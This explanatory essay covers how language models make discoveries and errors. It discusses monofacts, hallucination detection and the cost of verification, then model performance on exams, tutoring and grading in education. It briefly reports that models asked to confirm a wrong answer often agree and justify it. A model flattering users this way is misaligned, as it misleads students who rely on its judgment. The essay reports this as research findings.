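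Exact recovery can also undercount discoveries, because a different formula might meet all the requirements in the prompt. And a formula can be new to the database without being new to science. Uzunoglu and colleagues checked this indirectly. Before fine-tuning, both models predicted the text describing 2025 materials less well than text describing the training materials. About 72 percent of the test materials also had a combination of elements absent from the training examples.

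### Are the monofacts really the cause?

A training set with more monofacts usually covers more combinations of elements, and this diversity might be what increases discovery. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets that each had 10,000 examples and covered 5,000 combinations. Discovery still rose as the monofact rate went from 0 to 0.4.

This rules out the number of combinations as the explanation, but not how the examples are spread among them. At a rate of 0, every combination has two examples. At 0.4, 4,000 combinations have one example each, and the remaining 1,000 have six each. The model may have learned more from these larger groups, where it could compare several materials made of the same elements. A better control would be an equally uneven training set in which every combination appears at least twice.

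In another check, they trained gpt-oss-20b on the second-stage materials three or five times instead of once, and discovery stayed roughly flat as the monofact rate rose. Compared with a single pass, the extra passes increased discovery at low monofact rates but reduced it at high ones.

They attribute this to calibration, which worsened with repetition, especially at high monofact rates. Their theory is compatible with that explanation but doesn't require it, because calibration error lowers the lower limit on discovery and raises the upper one, so discovery could rise, fall or stay the same. A simpler explanation is that after five passes through the data, the model has seen every "monofact" five times.

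Monofacts from one field sometimes helped in the other. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on materials and DNA together, it generally recovered more materials as the monofact rate of the DNA examples rose, though not at every step. At the highest rate, it did slightly better than a model trained on materials alone, but it was also trained on twice as many second-stage examples. A model trained only on DNA recovered far fewer materials, and the monofact rate made no difference. So training on monofacts doesn't seem to give a model a general ability to make discoveries without knowledge of the field.

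Whether false answers increase along with discoveries depends on the test. On materials held back from the 2024 snapshot, gpt-oss-20b gave more correct new answers as the monofact rate rose, but also more false ones, which the theory predicts. On the 2025 materials, 98 to 99 percent of its answers were outside the training data at every monofact rate, so that share could hardly grow, and discoveries replaced false answers as the rate rose.

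Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of elements, which was much less like the training sets in the 2025 materials than in the held-back 2024 materials. Good–Turing estimation applies only to further samples from the same source, so the theory doesn't predict what happens on later materials. Unfortunately, scientists looking for discoveries usually work with materials that differ from the training data in this way. The result on the later materials is also more encouraging, but so far only experiments support it.

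### Can unfamiliarity warn a user?

If models make more false statements where they have little training data, low coverage in that data might be a sign that a statement is false. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), using the RedPajama models because their training corpus is public. They counted how often short runs of tokens from questions and answers appeared in 1.3 trillion tokens of training data.

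Coverage alone was a weak predictor of whether the model answered correctly. In comparisons between a question it got right and one it got wrong, from two sets of general-knowledge questions, the one it got right had higher coverage only about six times in ten. The probability the model assigned to its answer was a better predictor. Common answers were not reliably correct either, because some of the most frequent were stock phrases that the model produced when it was wrong.

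Adding the counts to the model's probabilities helped a little. On TriviaQA, where guessing would score 50 percent, a simple classifier's accuracy at spotting wrong answers rose from 77.3 to 78.1 percent. On a second set of questions, it rose from 58.8 to 72.7 percent. The counts helped less than this second gain suggests, because a plain cutoff on the model's probability already scored 64.2 percent, and the results varied a lot between runs.

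Short runs of words are a crude measure of what a corpus covers. One test question is which two authors wrote the Communist Manifesto, published on "Feb 21, 1848". The fragment "on Feb 21" appears about 29,000 times in the corpus, but almost none of those passages would help answer the question.

*At the Edge of Understanding*, which used misspelled stories as a clear case of unfamiliar input, looks for warning signs inside the model instead. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few *features* from a stock of thousands. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. Unfamiliar input tends to activate more features, including rare ones, and the description is often less accurate. The paper combines these signs into an energy score:

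energy = (description error / typical error) + Σ *zᵢ* log((1 − *pᵢ*)/*pᵢ*)

Here *zᵢ* is how strongly feature *i* is active, and *pᵢ* is how often it is active on ordinary training text. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing to the score, because log 1 is zero. One that is active 1 percent of the time adds 4.6 times its strength. A developer can calculate the score before the model starts to answer.

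In the small model trained on stories, nearly 30 percent more features were active when every word contained a typo. The researchers then put typos into exam questions from MMLU. With typos in only 5 percent of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67 to 51 percent, and the number of active features rose. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91 to 86 percent, but the researchers couldn't count its active features because OpenAI hasn't released its parameters.

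Users can see typos without this method, though. It would be more useful if it could detect gaps in a model's knowledge when a question looks ordinary, but the typo tests don't show that it can. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Every word of the question is common, but the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The disagreement between its answers was a better warning than the question's wording.

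When a model goes beyond human knowledge, its true statements are just as absent from the training data as its false ones, so a warning triggered by unfamiliar statements will flag both. A scientist can use the warning to identify answers that need checking, but not to predict which will pass.

The same difficulty affects a remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing scores higher than admitting uncertainty. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 percent confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. This rule is sensible for factual questions such as birthdays, but it would suppress every conjecture in the worked example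 above, because none has more than a 40 percent chance of being true. For research, it would be better for the model to offer the conjecture and state its probability.

### The cost of checking

False statements matter more when they are expensive to find. If a fraction *q* of a model's candidates are true, a scientist has to check an average of 1/*q* candidates to find a true one. On the frontier in the worked example, that is between 2.5 and 10 checks. If a check costs $1, the difference is trivial. If a check is a laboratory experiment that costs $20,000, a discovery costs between $50,000 and $200,000.

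Formal proofs are among the easiest results to check. Lean rejects invalid proofs automatically, so no mathematician had to read GPT-6 Astra's many failed attempts at Erdős conjectures. The effort went into generating the attempts. Aletheia's answers were in ordinary prose, so people had to find the errors that its automatic check had missed.

The materials experiment shows roughly how much testing is needed when no such checker exists. When gpt-oss-20b received only the list of elements, it proposed an average of 13.7 different formulas for each problem in 16 attempts, and the right formula was among them for 13.9 percent of the problems. A chemist who tried every formula would therefore test about 98 for each one that matched the database, although a few of the others might also be real materials.

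Quick partial checks can shorten such a list. In MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆, for example, the electric charges of the parts should cancel. Manganese contributes +2, the three iron atoms +6, the two antimony atoms +10 and the six phosphate groups −18, for a total of zero. A program could reject thousands of unbalanced formulas in a second. But swapping the numbers of iron and manganese atoms gives Mn₃FeSb₂(PO₄)₆, which also balances and also has 36 atoms. To choose between the two, a chemist would have to simulate their stability in detail or try to make them.

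Some laboratory work is cheap per candidate. The DNA data came from a type of experiment that measures thousands of sequences at once, so adding one more costs little. Materials that need separate recipes and furnace conditions can't be tested together this way. A negative result can also be harder to interpret in the laboratory than in Lean. A proof that Lean rejects fails as written, whereas a chemist who can't make a compound may have used the wrong temperature.

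## Novel problems in the classroom: when a student can trust an AI answer

A student who doubts a model's answer to a homework problem often can't check it, because students who can check an answer rarely need to ask for it. A chemist who doubts a model's formula can at least try to make the compound, but the student has the advantage that training corpora cover most coursework well. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU exam questions and found the correct answer in the results for 25 percent of them.

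Models make few mistakes on the most familiar material. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms, where a tutoring model called LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages to pupils studying mathematics. The human tutors supervising it flagged factual errors in five. At that rate, a pupil who received 20 messages a week would see an error about once a school year.

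The harder case is a problem that looks standard but has a changed condition that rules out the usual method. An expert sees this at once, but a beginner may not know the condition matters.

### New exam questions and old ones

In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) compared old and new physics problems at University College London (UCL), in a test similar to the GSM8K comparison. They gave models 18 problems from an older set, nearly all solvable from the text alone, and 15 new ones that required reading a diagram. They asked for three solutions to each problem and graded the working as well as the answer.

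| Subject | GPT-5.1, older problems | GPT-5.1, new problems | Gemini 3.0 Pro, older problems | Gemini 3.0 Pro, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical mechanics | 98.7% | 95.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Quantum mechanics | 100% | 95.1% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Electromagnetism | 98.0% | 93.7% | 96.6% | 100% |

Gemini did about as well on the new problems as on the older ones. GPT-5.1 scored about four points lower on the new ones, but the diagrams could explain that, and with only five new problems per subject, a few lost marks make that much difference. One of the "new" problems was an old circuit problem in a new form.

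Models seem to have more trouble with pictures than with novelty. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (Bralin and Rebello, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on end-of-chapter problems from a standard textbook, Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*. The model solved 96 percent of the text-only problems but only 79 percent of those that also needed an image.

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, tested GPT-5.1 on screenshots of questions from two well-known physics tests. It got 76 percent right in mechanics and 57 percent in electricity and magnetism, far below its scores on UCL's new diagrams. Much of the gap is probably due to the instructions, since Deutsch and Oca let the model answer only with a letter, while Donaldson and colleagues asked it to work step by step.

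Models have also done well on recent medical exams. In *When AI models take the exam*, five models took the final exams in four courses at Miguel Hernández University in Spain. Depending on the course, the models averaged between 7.5 and 9.9 out of 10, and the students between 4.3 and 7.3. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025 got 95.6 to 97.2 percent of the questions right on Japan's 2019 and 2025 national medical exams combined. If each exam supplied about half of the 793 questions, the weakest model must have got at least 91 percent right on the 2025 exam. That exam had little time to spread online before the models were trained.

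Removing the answer options lowered the scores of two specialised medical models by about 40 points in an earlier test, but it affects some strong models less. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 90.7 to 88.9 percent.

Law professors at the University of Maryland grade models' answers to their final exams on the same curve as their students'. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 earned grades from A+ to B in spring 2025, up from GPT-4-turbo's B+ to D three semesters earlier. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, tested a year after o3, earned grades in the A range and one B+, no clear improvement on o3.

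In a blind test, law professors preferred AI answers on contract law to other professors' answers in 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Stanford University, 2026). A preference doesn't show that an answer is right, but Salinas et al. (2026), who ran the test, point out that many legal questions have no single correct answer to compare with.

When a strong model disagrees with an answer key, the key may be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 expert-written physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. It attributed 8 of the failures to the model and 86 to faulty questions or keys. Without the faulty items, the model's score rose from 47 to 79 percent. The new score may be too high if the audit overlooked faulty keys that matched the model's answers. The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept questions that earlier models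 got wrong. Selecting questions this way would tend to collect faulty keys, so an ordinary course should have far fewer.

Strong models can therefore solve most new course problems, but a misleading detail can still throw them off. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tests models on a privately written graduate economics exam. Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem made the models less accurate, yet they rated the problem as easier. Such a rating would falsely reassure a student who asked the model how hard the problem was.

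### A block on a slope

One of UCL's new problems shows how a small change can defeat a familiar method. In a simplified version of the standard problem, a 2-kilogram block sits on a frictionless slope at an angle *θ* of 30 degrees. How hard must someone push, parallel to the slope, to hold it still? Gravity pulls the block down the slope with a force of *mg* sin *θ*, where *m* is its mass and *g* is 9.8, so the push is

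*F* = *mg* sin *θ* = 2 × 9.8 × 0.5 = 9.8 newtons

Now suppose the push is horizontal. Only part of it, *F* cos *θ*, acts along the slope. This part has to equal *mg* sin *θ*, so

*F* = *mg* tan *θ* = 2 × 9.8 × 0.577 = 11.3 newtons

The familiar formula gives a push too weak to stop the block from sliding down. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes used it on UCL's problem because they misread the diagram and treated the push as parallel to the slope. Donaldson and colleagues think that models default to the most common version of a problem in such cases. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did much better.

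Some of the checks a student could try miss this mistake. Checking the units doesn't help, because both formulas give a force. Trying a gentle slope doesn't help much either, because at 5 degrees the two answers differ by only 0.4 percent.

Checking a limiting case can reveal the error if the student picks the right case. On level ground, both formulas correctly give zero. If the slope is vertical, the familiar formula gives *mg*, which would mean that someone could hold a block against a frictionless wall by pushing sideways with a force equal to its weight. But the block would slide down however hard the person pushed. The correct formula gives a force that grows without limit as the slope approaches vertical.

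A second, more reliable method uses energy. If the push moves the block slowly up the slope by a distance *d*, the block rises by *d* sin *θ*, which takes *mgd* sin *θ* of energy. The block also moves *d* cos *θ* horizontally, so the push supplies *Fd* cos *θ*. Setting these equal gives *F* = *mg* tan *θ* again, without splitting any force into parts.

Solving the problem again the same way is a weaker check, because the student and the model may share a misconception. In *VArsity* (2025), an account of a power engineering course, one student solved a problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer and didn't know how to proceed.

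Asking the model again can reveal a mistake, but only if its mistakes vary. On the slope problem, the older models' scores varied a lot between attempts, so a student who asked three times might well have gotten different answers. But Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of their questions 100 times, and on two mechanics questions it chose the same wrong answer every time.

A student who looks for a source has to make sure it covers the altered condition. A textbook page about a push parallel to the slope would seem to confirm the wrong answer. The same can happen in law when a rule changes. Under the Chevron doctrine, American courts deferred to a government agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. The ruling came after o3's training cutoff, which is how the Maryland professors explain the model's worst grade, in administrative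 law. A 2023 textbook would have supported o3's outdated answer.

### How many learners notice a mistake

Learners often don't check a chatbot's answers. Tiffany Li of the Stevens Institute of Technology and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted errors in its answers. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants could consult an online textbook and a search engine and earn a small cash bonus for reporting problems, but they had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error.

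Some participants may have noticed errors without reporting them, but their work suggests that most didn't notice them. Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those who encountered none. Some said they saw no need to check an answer that didn't conflict with what they already knew, which is a poor test for a beginner. Others assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were.

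Students do much better when they have studied the subject and are asked to judge an answer. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four of GPT-5.1's solutions, two right and two wrong. The students accepted only 7.9 percent of the wrong ones but also rejected 21.1 percent of the right ones. Students who used AI more frequently tended to judge less accurately.

Suppose students with these error rates judge 1,000 answers from a model that is right 95 percent of the time. They would accept about 4 of the 50 wrong answers and reject about 200 of the 950 right ones. Only 0.5 percent of accepted answers would be wrong, but four in five rejected answers would be right. Doubts like these are still worth following up.

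More complicated solutions are harder to judge. In the power engineering course, 30 students looked for three errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1. Eleven found all three and seven found none.

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, found a less discouraging result in a randomized trial with 252 learners. People who received wrong feedback on all 12 mathematics problems still learned more than people who received no feedback. They were more confused and spent more time on the problems, so they may have learned by working out what was wrong. When half the feedback was wrong, people did not learn significantly more than those who received none. This may be because people soon become suspicious of a tutor that is always wrong. They have much less reason to suspect a real tutor that is wrong once in 700 messages.

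Warnings from the chatbot help only partly. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effect on their learning was mixed. When every answer carries a warning, learners can't tell from the warning which answer to check. Shorter replies helped learners spot faulty logic.

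The students who most need help may also get worse answers. In a pilot for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) 24x7 Tutor* (Nikolic, Vu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 made more errors when the student's answers were wrong. *Where LLMs Fail* (Choi and Smith, 2026) warns that a model asked to confirm a wrong answer will often agree and justify it. A student can reduce this risk by asking for a solution before showing the model an answer.

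### Correct solutions that the tutor didn't expect

The opposite risk is that the tutor rejects or discourages a student's unusual solution even though it works. In *MUSE*, Cen and Sonkar (2026) simulated conversations about 150 programming problems that each have at least three valid solutions. In one problem, the student has to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The simulated student proposed comparing every pair, which works but takes up to 499,500 comparisons for a list of 1,000 numbers. The tutor, Meta's Llama 3.3, called this a good start but steered the student towards storing each number and looking up its partner, which is much faster.

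The researchers tested four open models as tutors and made sure the student's approach differed from any the tutor had already suggested. The tutors supported the student's approach, or gave advice that fitted any approach, in only 28 to 59 percent of conversations. The rate depended on the model, whether the tutor first asked what the student had tried, and whether the student's reasons were sound.

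A beginner who is steered toward a faster method may conclude that the first idea was a mistake, although steering is milder than marking the solution wrong. Faster methods are worth learning eventually, but the tutors didn't reliably suggest a better method once the student had finished, when it would have done less harm. Fine-tuning on examples of good tutoring raised one model's support for soundly reasoned approaches from 51 to 61 percent. The study didn't test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

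Automatic graders sometimes reject correct answers because they are written differently from the answer key. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2025), a model that compared answers with a key was wrong in 6.3 percent of cases, for example because it treated 2/4 and 0.5 as different. *EduWild* (2026) lists chatbot failures that include rejecting a valid proof because it differs from the reference answer.

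Newer models agree more closely with human graders. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) finds that, on two computer science exams, the stronger commercial models differed from human graders no more than the human graders differed from each other. In *Grading Machines* (2026), by Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, models' grades for law exams had a correlation of up to 0.93 with professors' grades when the models were given a detailed rubric. But if one answer in 50 takes an unusual approach, a model could misjudge every such answer and still agree closely with the professors overall.

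Donaldson and colleagues found that models graded perfect handwritten physics solutions almost exactly as people did, but were less reliable when a student's work was flawed or incomplete. In one case, a student used 0.16 metres instead of 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 4 marks out of 5 and the human grader gave 1, though another human might well have agreed with Gemini.

Models can also miss bad reasoning behind a right answer. For example, a pupil can cross out both sixes in 16/64 and get the correct answer, 1/4. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, looked for cases like this in real answers from a mathematics platform. Even their best model raised about four false alarms for every real misconception it found, so a teacher would have to follow up about five warnings to find one pupil who needed help.

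A model that can answer an exam question may still give poor feedback on a student's answer. In 2023, 40 to 54 percent of a University of Wollongong law chatbot's conversations about short criminal cases contained some faulty feedback, compared with 6 to 27 percent for simple factual questions. The university's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* adds that newer models, including GPT-4.5, weren't consistently better when the researchers repeated the conversations that had gone wrong. They haven't reported results for 2026 models.

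### Assignments meant to be beyond AI

AI now seems able to solve new problems at the level of ordinary coursework, although teachers often hear that they should set such problems because it can't. The Maryland professors used their own exams, and UCL's physicists wrote new problems, yet models did well on both. Those models are weaker than GPT-6 Astra, which proved a conjecture that had been open since 1962. Newness alone is unlikely to make such a model fail a question that a second-year student can answer in an hour. However, there seem to be no direct tests of late-2026 models on "AI-proof" assignments, and a model that solves hard problems may still fail some easy ones.

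A teacher could instead add a trap to a problem, such as an irrelevant detail or an altered condition. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), subtle changes to elementary problems cut the scores of leading models by more than half. But a trap will also catch honest students, and it may stop working on models within months, as the horizontal push did between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

Local facts are a better obstacle, because no training corpus contains this week's laboratory measurements or what someone said in a seminar. But they stop a model only if the student can't give them to it, and a student can usually paste in the measurements or a page of notes.

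It makes sense for a student who uses AI honestly to check first whether the model is missing information specific to the course. Physics textbooks often define *W* as the work a gas does, while chemistry textbooks usually define it as the work done on the gas. If a gas absorbs 500 joules of heat and does 200 joules of work as it expands, its energy rises by 300 joules under either convention, but *W* is +200 in one course and −200 in the other. A model that hasn't been told which course the student is taking may give the wrong sign without making any mistake in physics. UCL's models also repeatedly lost marks on one question because they didn't state that light is an electromagnetic wave, which the mark scheme required. Giving the model the course's definitions and mark scheme would prevent many such errors.

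Choi and Smith recommend assessing students' reasoning and their ability to explain it. A model can also write a convincing explanation, so a teacher who wants to know what the student understands has to ask in person or supervise the work. New problems are still useful for this. A teacher could ask a student who has solved the standard slope problem what happens when the push becomes horizontal, or ask the class to find a planted error in a solution.
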